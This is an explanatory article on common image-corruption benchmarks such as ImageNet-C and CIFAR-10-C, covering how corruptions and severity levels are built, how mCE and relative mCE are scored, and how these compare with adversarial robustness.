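# Common image corruptions as robustness benchmarks, and what they reveal about model fragility

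## Corrupted, unstable and adversarial inputs defined

Common image corruptions are changes such as noise, blur, fog, altered brightness and heavy compression that degrade a photograph without changing its subject. People can usually still recognize the subject, but image-recognition models do so less reliably, and corruption benchmarks measure how well they perform. To build one, researchers take correctly labeled photographs, corrupt each one in a fixed way at several strengths, and count how many a model still labels correctly. They use the count to compare models and training methods. Many researchers also treat it as a sign of how a model would handle inputs unlike any it has learned from, perhaps even inputs designed by an attacker.

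### Images, classifiers and test error

A computer represents a photograph as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each ranges from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a research dataset with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, whose standard task has a thousand classes, often enter a model at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and any change to the image as a move from one point to another.

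A classifier is a function, written f, from such arrays to labels. A neural network learns this function during training, when an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters until its answers mostly match the labels on a large set of examples. Researchers then run the network on a separate test set. The clean error is the share of undamaged test images that the network labels incorrectly. ResNet-50, a widely used network from the mid-2010s, has a clean error of 23.9% on ImageNet.

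A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a low error on clean images shows only that the model can handle images like those it was trained on. In use, cameras also take pictures at dusk, in rain and through dirty lenses. The difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives is called distribution shift, and inputs that differ in this way are called out-of-distribution. A corruption benchmark creates a known kind of shift. Because the underlying photographs and labels stay the same, any fall in accuracy comes from the corruption.

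### One photograph, changed in three ways

A photograph of a panda can be stored as about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising every number by 0.08, or about 20 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, makes the picture slightly paler. Gaussian noise of the same strength changes each number by a separate random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.08. Some pixels brighten and others darken, so the picture looks grainy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added noise of this strength to such a photograph, and their ImageNet network labelled about one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle".

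They also ran an attack on the same photograph. An attack uses the network's gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a small change in each pixel value, to search for a nearby image that the network gets wrong. The noisy copies lie about 31.4 from the original in straight-line distance. The attack reached an error at 0.189, more than 160 times closer. When any wrong class counted, it reached an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

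The paler panda and the grainy panda are corrupted images, which someone can make without knowing anything about the network. Making an adversarial perturbation involves searching for a change that fools a particular model, although the result sometimes fools other models too.

### Three kinds of robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish three properties that are often all called "robustness". Below, x is a test image with correct label y, P is the probability over randomly drawn pairs (x, y), and E is an average.

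Corruption robustness is average accuracy on damaged images:

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

A classifier's corruption robustness is its accuracy on corrupted test images, averaged over a set of corruptions. Ideally, the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody has those frequencies. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built, gives equal weight to 15 types, so fog counts as much as compression even where fog is rare.

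Perturbation robustness is the stability of the answer under tiny changes t, which again owe nothing to the classifier:

E_t [ P( f(t(x)) = f(x) ) ]

The formula compares a classifier's answers before and after the change without using the correct label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 100%. Stability is therefore worth having only alongside accuracy, but measuring it reveals a separate failing. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured it on short sequences of frames in which, for instance, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. On sequences that gradually change the scale, the network ResNet-18 switched its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. A change that improves accuracy can also reduce stability. Adding batch normalization, a standard rescaling step, to the older network VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable.

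Adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation δ whose size stays within a small radius. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common shorthand for it:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Read literally, this is too lenient. The minimum stands outside the probability, so a single δ has to serve for every image at once. Suppose a test set of two images, where one perturbation spoils only image A and another spoils only image B. No single δ spoils both, and the formula returns 50%. An attacker who may treat each image separately spoils both, and the true figure is zero. The definition that researchers actually work with is per image:

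P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

This is the share of images on which no perturbation within radius ε causes an error. Ford and colleagues describe it geometrically as the probability that the nearest misclassified point is farther than ε from a random test image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, also uses the per-image definition.

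### Average case and worst case

The panda example shows how far average and worst-case performance can diverge. Noise of size 31.4 makes the model label the panda a poodle only once in a thousand tries, so its average performance is excellent. Yet some perturbation of size 0.2 or less also causes it to fail.

They also differ in how well researchers can measure them. Measuring corruption accuracy takes only one pass over a fixed set of images. Computing exact worst-case accuracy on adversarial inputs is impractical for networks of realistic size, because the problem is NP-hard (no fast general method is known) even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues point out that this share is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust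 than it is.

Some papers study robustness between the average case and the worst case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, noted that the same networks withstand random noise fairly well but worst-case perturbations badly. They analysed a "semi-random" regime, in which the attacker may search only within a randomly chosen subset of directions, and derived bounds that move from the random case to the worst case as the number of directions grows. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relaxes the per-image definition by letting a classifier fail on a small proportion of the perturbations around an image. The smaller that proportion, the stricter the requirement. It allows these failures because a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost in worst-case training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly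 describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but too conservative. Corruption benchmarks still measure average-case robustness.

### How large is a perturbation?

The radius ε presupposes a way of measuring size. Two measures, or norms, dominate. For a perturbation that changes the n numbers of an image by δ₁, δ₂, … δₙ, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length,

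‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number,

‖δ‖∞ = max( |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ| )

The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench limits attacks to a radius of 8/255 in l-infinity or, in a separate ranking, 0.5 in l2. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 meets the l-infinity limit but gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Shifting a single number by 0.5 meets the l2 limit but is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit.

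Both limits are tiny compared with the usual corruptions. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports the l2 size of every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, along with the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network that scores 95.1% on clean images. Some of its figures, averaged over the benchmark's five strengths, are as follows.

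| Corruption | Mean l2 size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.1 | 93.3% |
| Fog | 6.8 | 88.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 6.1 | 84.4% |
| Glass blur | 5.3 | 56.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.0 | 47.1% |
| JPEG compression | 2.0 | 79.3% |

The size of a corruption is a poor guide to its harm. The brightness change is the largest in the table but lowers accuracy by less than two points, while noise a little over half as large lowers it by 48. Elastic distortion even gets smaller in l2 as its nominal strength rises, from 7.37 at the mildest level to 4.76 at the most severe. Adversarial perturbations are much smaller. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an average l2 size of 0.21 for the smallest error-inducing perturbations its attack found, about a nineteenth of the mean size of the noise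 in the table.

This is because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. We can picture the boundary between "panda" and "poodle" as a flat wall near the image, where only movement straight towards the wall brings an error closer. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.54, but spreads that length over 3,072 directions, so the part that points at the wall is typically only about 0.1. An adversarial perturbation points entirely towards the wall. Ford and colleagues built on this picture to argue that errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples. A brightness change also has a single direction, but the wall is apparently far away in that direction, perhaps because ordinary training photographs already vary in brightness.

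Adversarial robustness tests limit perturbations by a fixed norm and radius. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) observes that corruption robustness tests rarely use norms and instead imitate the effects of cameras, hardware and weather on images.

### Does the label survive?

Every accuracy figure above measures how often a model's prediction for a damaged image matches the label of the undamaged one. Ford and colleagues state that they assume the correct label stays the same, and add that this assumption is common in work on random corruptions. Adversarial researchers also make this assumption, and keep perturbations small so that it holds. One rule of thumb, from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), is to measure the average distance a training image must move to become one of the opposite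 class, and to assume that a perturbation a tenth as long leaves the label unchanged. Corruptions are not limited in this way, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe theirs as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

Heavy fog can remove the information needed to classify an image. The photographed scene still contains a car, but if the fog is thick enough, a car and a lorry become the same grey rectangle. No classifier can then be right about both, so the best attainable accuracy drops below 100%, and the unavoidable errors are not evidence of a model's fragility. Comparisons between models are less affected because all of them face the same ceiling, but the absolute gap between clean and corrupted accuracy overstates how much accuracy better software could recover.

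Whether a blurred photograph can still be labelled correctly depends on the label set. Blur that erases the texture of a dog's coat may make two breeds indistinguishable while leaving both easy to tell from a car. The photograph would then still have a clear label in a test with ten broad classes, but not in one with a thousand fine-grained classes.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people damaged images for a fifth of a second each, asked whether each contained a car, and looked for the level of damage at which accuracy dropped. On a scale from 0 (no visible degradation) to 1, accuracy held up to 0.98 for defocus blur on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C's defocus blur, frost and Gaussian noise all stay within the range people tolerated, which supports the assumption that people can still recognize images with those corruptions.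 Its brightness changes go beyond that range. The study did not test fog, and because people only had to detect a car, the blur result does not show that they could still tell dog breeds apart.

An image can still contain the information needed to label it after a corruption exceeds human tolerance. CIFAR-10-C's brightness changes also exceed what people tolerated at a glance, yet the network in the table above classified 93.3% of those images correctly. Hu and colleagues note that the effect also depends on the original image, since brightening a dark photograph can make its subject easier to see, while brightening a pale one washes it out.

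The assumption fails when the corruption changes the property being classified. If a classifier sorts street photographs into day and dusk, brightening a dusk picture enough makes "day" the correct answer. The benchmark would then mark a correct response as an error and reward a model for ignoring the evidence. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) makes a similar point about norms by showing two perturbations of ImageNet images with the same l2 size, one invisible and one that changes what the picture means. A classifier that resists every perturbation of that size must fail to detect the meaningful one. An l-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, although random noise of that magnitude does not change what the image shows. What counts as a corruption therefore depends on the task, and a set of corruptions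 designed for recognising everyday objects may not suit other tasks.

### Where the practice came from

Speech recognition researchers began testing on deliberately degraded inputs before vision researchers did. Street noise, background chatter and wind are common in real recordings, and the speech field had shared test sets of noisy audio by 2000. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, speech researchers paid more attention to these everyday corruptions than to adversarial audio, while in vision "robustness" had come to mean almost only adversarial robustness.

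Image studies followed between 2016 and 2018. Vasiljevic and colleagues examined blur in 2016. The next year, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. That same year, Dodge and Karam, and separately Geirhos and colleagues, compared networks with human observers on degraded pictures. Temel and colleagues assembled sets of corrupted images of traffic signs and household objects. These groups used different corruptions at different strengths, so their results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered ImageNet-C as a common standard, partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

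## Corruption types and severity levels

ImageNet-C is a test set built from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of simulated corruption to every photograph, each at five severity levels, producing 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The corruption types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital.

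Real corruptions vary even at a fixed severity. Two fogs of equal density, for example, have thick patches in different places. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore randomized their corruption programs where they could, so each photograph gets its own fog pattern.

### What each program does

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adaptation of the original corruption code. Its developers list three changes: support for other image sizes, a new motion-blur routine and the removal of an adversarial attack. They also rewrote the glass-blur loop to run faster. The settings below come from their version, for ImageNet-sized images. Where a program has several settings, the last column gives the most informative one.

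| Type | What it imitates | Method | Level 1 → level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random amount to every number | Standard deviation 0.08 → 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Light arriving as separate photons | Draws a random photon count for every number | 60 → 3 photons at full brightness |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets random numbers to their minimum or maximum | 3% → 27% of numbers |
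| Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | Averages each pixel over a disk | Radius 3 → 10 pixels |
| Glass blur | A frosted window | Blurs, swaps nearby pixels, blurs again | Swaps up to 1 → 4 pixels away |
| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Smears the picture along a random angle | Spread of 3 → 15 pixels |
| Zoom blur | A camera rushing at its subject | Averages progressively enlarged copies | Up to 10% → 30% enlargement |
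| Snow | Falling snow | Whitens the picture and adds streaked flakes | Weight of original 0.8 → 0.55 |
| Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Blends in a picture of frost | Weight of frost 0.4 → 0.75 |
| Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud map | Thickness 1.5 → 3 |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | Raises the brightness of every pixel | Increase of 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Contrast | Changing light and object colour | Pulls every number towards the image's average | Keeps 40% → 5% of contrast |
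| Elastic distortion | Stretching of small regions | Shifts pixels along a random, smooth pattern | Several settings |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a small image | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again | Shrinks to 60% → 25% of width |
| JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | Saves the picture at low quality | Quality 25 → 7 |

The fog program begins with a cloud map, which it builds by the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm takes the corners of a square grid, fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller and smaller random amounts. The result is a patchy texture h with values between 0 and 1. The program then computes

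x′ = (x + c·h) · m / (m + c)

where x is a number in the original image, m is the largest number in that image and c is the thickness. In a photograph that contains some pure white, m is 1, so the original keeps 40% of its contrast at level 1 and 25% at level 5. The cloud map takes no account of what the photograph shows. A car in the foreground gets, on average, as much fog as a hill behind it.

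Some of the programs cover less than their names suggest. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe brightness as varying with daylight, but the program only brightens pictures. They note that contrast can be high or low, but the program only lowers it. No program simply darkens the picture, so a model could do well on all 15 types and still fail on pictures taken at dusk. The frost program in YAMLE's code lists six pictures of frost but picks at random from only the first five, so all its frost is cropped from those five.

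### Four extra types for tuning

Developers who adjust a training method until it does well on ImageNet-C will overestimate how robust their model is. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply one extra corruption type per group for development, so that the 15 test types can stay unseen until the end. Speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise but is stronger in brighter pixels. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings that gives nearer pixels more weight. Spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens, and saturate changes the strength of the colours.

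The corruptions used for tuning are not always kept separate from those used for testing. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026), a test of methods for editing the internal representations of vision models, treats ImageNet-C as a collection of 19 corruptions. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also offers all 19 in one dataset. If a model was tuned on speckle noise, its average over all 19 types includes a corruption already used for tuning.

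### Gaussian noise and brightness step by step

To add Gaussian noise, the program first rescales the image to run from 0 to 1. For each number x it then draws a value z from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes

x′ = clip(x + σz, 0, 1)

where σ sets the strength, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Finally it multiplies by 255 to restore the original scale. Clipping matters more as the noise grows. In a mid-grey area, where x is 0.5, the level 1 noise almost never reaches either limit. At level 5 nearly a fifth of the numbers there end up at exactly 0 or 1.

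Brightness takes a detour through another way of describing colour. The program converts each pixel from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value, where value V is the largest of the three colour numbers. It leaves hue and saturation alone, computes

V′ = clip(V + b, 0, 1)

and converts back. A dull blue pixel of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) has a value of 0.6. At level 3, where b is 0.3, the value rises to 0.9 and the pixel becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), so the three colours keep their proportions. At level 5 every pixel whose value was 0.5 or more reaches the ceiling. A mid-grey road and a white van then turn the same white.

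YAMLE's code has these settings for the two programs, with a separate set for images of CIFAR-10 size:

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise σ, ImageNet size | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise σ, CIFAR-10 size | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brightness b, ImageNet size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Brightness b, CIFAR-10 size | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

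The five values in the second row average 0.074, which implies a mean l2 norm of about 4.1 over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Kireev and colleagues independently measured 4.0 on the released CIFAR-10-C images, which supports the row's values. Clipping would account for the small shortfall.

The noise on the panda in the previous section had a standard deviation of 0.08, so it was ImageNet-C's mildest level.

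### The CIFAR-10 version

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruption programs to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, producing 750,000 corrupted images. It is popular because it is small and quick to run. Nearly all of its settings are milder than ImageNet-C's. Its strongest noise, at 0.10, is weaker than level 2 in ImageNet-C, and its JPEG quality runs from 80 down to 40, while ImageNet-C starts at 25. Small images need milder settings because a blur ten pixels wide would wipe out most of an object only twenty pixels across.

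The same severity level means different things in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Contrast at level 5 keeps 15% of the original contrast in CIFAR-10-C and 5% in ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks were 85.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 version and 9.7% accurate on the ImageNet version. Part of that gap exists because ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes classification harder.

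Results on small images may not carry over to large ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper, that testing on corrupted 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger images. They still released CIFAR-10-C the following year to allow quicker experiments.

### What a severity level measures

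Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the settings, apparently by judgement, since the values follow no common rule. ImageNet-C's noise grows by about half from each level to the next, while its brightness rises in equal steps. Fog is equally thick at levels 3 and 4, and only the texture of the cloud map becomes more ragged. When Ford and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2015, its accuracy on fog fell only slightly, from 59.5% at level 3 to 58.1% at level 4.

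For some corruption types, the levels do not form a single scale. Spatter is water at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. Saturate reduces colour saturation at levels 1 and 2 and increases it from level 3 upwards. In CIFAR-10-C, elastic distortion at level 1 only tilts or stretches the whole image. Higher levels weaken this effect and add more fine local warping, which probably explains the fall in l2 size that Kireev and colleagues measured.

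Corruption types at the same severity level can differ widely in difficulty. The same Inception v3 model scored about as well on the most severe fog (51.0% at level 5) as on a moderate loss of contrast (53.9% at level 3). On level 5 contrast, it scored 9.7%.

No single rescaling of the severity levels would make the corruptions equally hard for every model, because difficulty depends on the model as well as the image. Averaged over the five levels, the ordinary Inception v3 scored 60.0% on fog and 40.3% on Gaussian noise, so noise was much harder. Ford and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on noisy images, and it scored 54.0% on fog and 67.5% on noise, so fog was harder for that model.

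Whether the object can still be identified at level 5 also depends on the corruption type. The noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. Lucky guesses are rare with a thousand classes, so the object must still be identifiable in nearly all of those images, and ordinary networks that misclassify them are missing usable information. Low accuracy does not prove that an image lacks such information. Level 5 contrast compresses the full range from black to white, 255 steps, into about 13. A person may see an almost uniform grey, but a program could recover a coarse version of the photograph by subtracting the average and multiplying by 20.

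### Other ways to choose the levels

Later benchmark designers tied their severity levels to measured performance. For ImageNet-C-bar, a set of different corruptions, they chose strengths at which a reference model's average error matched its average error on ImageNet-C. This helps in comparing the two sets, because if a second model does worse on the new one, the reason cannot just be that the new corruptions are stronger overall, as measured by the reference model's error. But the match holds only for the reference model. A designer who used the noise-trained Inception v3 as the reference would have needed stronger noise and thinner fog than one who used the ordinary version. And because only the average is matched, individual corruption types can still be much too easy or much too hard.

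LAION-C, a benchmark for models trained on very large collections of web images, has severity levels that run from corruption strengths at which humans or a model perform nearly perfectly to strengths at which they do no better than chance. This range guards against every model scoring 95%, or every model scoring 5%, which would make it impossible to tell good models from bad. The drawback is that the most severely corrupted images may contain little usable evidence, so including them in the average lowers every model's score without revealing much about any of them. A scale fitted to human performance should stay useful longer than one fitted to a model, because human vision will be much the same in ten years, while a model's successors may find its scale too easy within a year or two.

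ImageNet-C sets its severity levels by judgement, which requires no reference, and the levels don't have to change when models improve. However, this method gives no basis for comparing fog at level 3 with noise at level 3. Researchers who want to know how a model degrades can more safely follow one corruption type through its five levels, but they should check that the settings form a scale before plotting a curve.

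### The released files are harder than fresh corruptions

Researchers can download ImageNet-C's corrupted images, or they can run the corruption code on their own copy of ImageNet and pass each result to the model without saving it. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package on PyPI, makes the second method easy by taking an image, a corruption type and a severity level and returning the corrupted image. The two methods should give the same score, apart from small differences caused by randomness in the corruptions.

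Images in the released ImageNet-C files have light JPEG compression on top of their named corruption, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as JPEGs after corrupting them. Ford and colleagues tested the effect of this compression with an Inception v3 network trained on noise. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the network scored 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the released files. In one example, it labelled the uncompressed image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52%, although a person would struggle to tell the two apart.

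The wider results show that this is more than a constant penalty.

| Corruption | Ordinary network, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary network, released files | Noise-trained, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mean of five levels | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise, mean of five levels | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Glass blur, mean of five levels | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
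| Fog, level 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Fog, level 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |

Training on noise improves accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the corruptions are applied in memory, but by less than 4 points on the released files. On mild fog, it slightly lowers accuracy in memory and slightly raises it on the files. Two careful research groups could therefore test the same pair of networks on ImageNet-C and disagree about whether a training method brings a large improvement or a small one.

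The benefit on glass blur shrinks much less, from 13 points to 10.5, which suggests that the network had learned to handle one very specific kind of noise. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and a network trained on it can learn to filter out exactly that pattern. JPEG compression works on blocks of pixels and discards fine detail, so it leaves a different kind of noise, which the network was not trained on.

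Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to compression, which is a convincing explanation for noise. Other differences between copies of the benchmark may also matter. TensorFlow's developers had to correct the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing after they first released their regenerated ImageNet-C, so a model may score differently on the original and corrected versions.

In the instructions for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend using the released JPEGs so that every test uses identical images. These files suit most comparisons with published results, because the original ImageNet-C scores come from them. Measuring how a network handles Gaussian noise alone requires the in-memory version, which has no added JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its creators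 released it as uncompressed arrays of numbers.

Published averages also differ in which corruption types they include. Ford and colleagues could not run the code for motion blur, snow and frost, so their overall in-memory and file averages for ImageNet-C cover different corruptions. Their CIFAR-10-C average covers 15 types, but speckle noise and Gaussian blur, both from the extra set, replace Gaussian noise and frost. Researchers also disagree about how to turn such results into a single score, which the next section covers.

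### Object detection and scenes with depth

The method needs only images, labels and a measure of success, so it transfers easily to other tasks. One is object detection, in which a model must draw a box around every object in an image. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) applied the 15 corruption types at five severity levels to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes filmed from a car. Standard detectors performed 30% to 60% as well on the corrupted images as on clean ones.

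The assumption that corruption leaves labels correct is less safe for object detection than for classification. Unlike noise and fog, warping and zoom blur may shift a dog's outline by a few pixels, so that the original bounding box no longer fits exactly even though the label "dog" is still correct.

Street scenes also show up the flatness of ImageNet-C's fog. Real fog hides distant things first. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance d from the camera to each point in the scene. For fog they follow the standard optical model,

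x′ = x·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where A is the colour of the fog, β its density and t the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. With β at 0.1 per metre, a pedestrian 5 metres away keeps 61% of their contrast and one 30 metres away keeps 5%. Depth also lets the program focus on a near object and blur the background, or move a virtual camera so that near objects smear more than far ones.

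Few photographs come with measured distances, so Kar and colleagues use another neural network to estimate depth for those that don't, including ImageNet's. Where that network misjudges depth, the fog will be thick in the wrong places, though probably still more realistic than fog made from a cloud map that doesn't depend on the scene.

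## How corruption robustness is scored

Testing a network on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each of the 15 corruption types at each severity level. To rank networks, researchers have to reduce these to a single number, and some simply take the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for difficulty before averaging, because an error rate that is poor on one corruption may be good on another. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, mislabels 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over the five levels. A network that mislabels 60% of both is slightly worse than AlexNet on brightness and far better on impulse noise.

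### Corruption error and mCE

For each corruption type c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors at the five severity levels and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates on that corruption and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The result is the corruption error. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

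Suppose a baseline and a newer model have these error rates on one corruption. The clean error rates are real figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the rest are invented.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.5% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Model | 23.9% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 85% | 270 |

The model's corruption error is 270/350, or 77%. It makes about three quarters as many mistakes as the baseline.

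An mCE compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, so it isn't the percentage of images the network mislabels. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but mislabels about 61% of the corrupted images. The second figure comes from multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's error on that type and averaging the results. An mCE can also exceed 100, and SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, scores 104.4.

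The choice of baseline can change how models rank, though any baseline gives a usable score. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong, in which case the mCE is the plain average error. Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a point of error on brightness count about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. If one developer cuts brightness error by 10 points and another cuts impulse noise error by 12, the first lowers mCE more, even though the second lowers the plain average more.

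### Relative mCE

A network can have a low mCE just because it is good at recognizing undamaged photographs. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at every level before dividing:

Relative CE_c = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₅ − E_clean)] / [(A₁ − A_clean) + … + (A₅ − A_clean)]

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types. In the example, the model's increases over its clean error add up to 150.5 points across the five levels, and the baseline's add up to 132.5, so the relative figure is 114%. The model makes fewer errors than the baseline at every level, but its error rises more in total from its clean error.

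(The formula as printed in the paper lacks the inner brackets, so a programmer who copied it literally would subtract the clean error only once. ResNet-50's published relative score on Gaussian noise, 104, fits five subtractions. One subtraction would give about 83.)

At levels 1 to 3, the model loses slightly less accuracy than the baseline, for instance 26.1 points against 26.5 at level 3. Its score reaches 114% because it loses more than the baseline at levels 4 and 5, where the baseline is already wrong 80% and 90% of the time and has little accuracy left to lose. A weak baseline's low accuracy therefore limits how much it can lose. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every photograph the same label has the same error on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score.

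Small denominators can also distort relative scores. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so a moderate difference in points becomes a large ratio. SqueezeNet's relative score on JPEG compression is 229, which alone raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 117.9.

*Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020) gives a CIFAR-10 example in which a network scored worse on relative mCE than an ordinarily trained baseline, despite being more accurate on clean images and, on average, on corrupted ones. The network was trained with Parseval, a method that limits how sharply a network's output can change. Parseval lowered the clean error from 11.9% to 10.2% and the average corrupted error from 31.6% to 30.5%. Because the clean error fell further than the corrupted error, the relative mCE rose from the baseline's 100 to 103.

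### Did robustness improve from AlexNet to ResNet?

The 2019 comparison covered networks that researchers had developed since 2012, all trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Some of the results are as follows.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
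| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

Whether that is right depends on how one compares two networks with different accuracies on clean images. Croce and colleagues publish plain accuracies on clean and corrupted images for AlexNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, an image transformer from a 2022 paper on corruption robustness. The table below converts these accuracies to error rates and shows three ways to measure the drop in performance.

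| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | Accuracy lost | Share of accuracy kept | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.8% | 78.9% | 35.1 points | 38% | 1.8 times |
| ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 60.5% | 37.2 points | 51% | 2.6 times |
| DeiT-B | 18.6% | 32.5% | 13.8 points | 83% | 1.7 times |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the number of accuracy points lost to corruption stayed about the same, the share of accuracy kept rose, and error grew by a larger factor. All three are reasonable measures of "robustness in itself". Relative mCE is based on points lost, so the claim that robustness changed little holds only for that measure. DeiT-B does better than both older networks on all three, so the later progress doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

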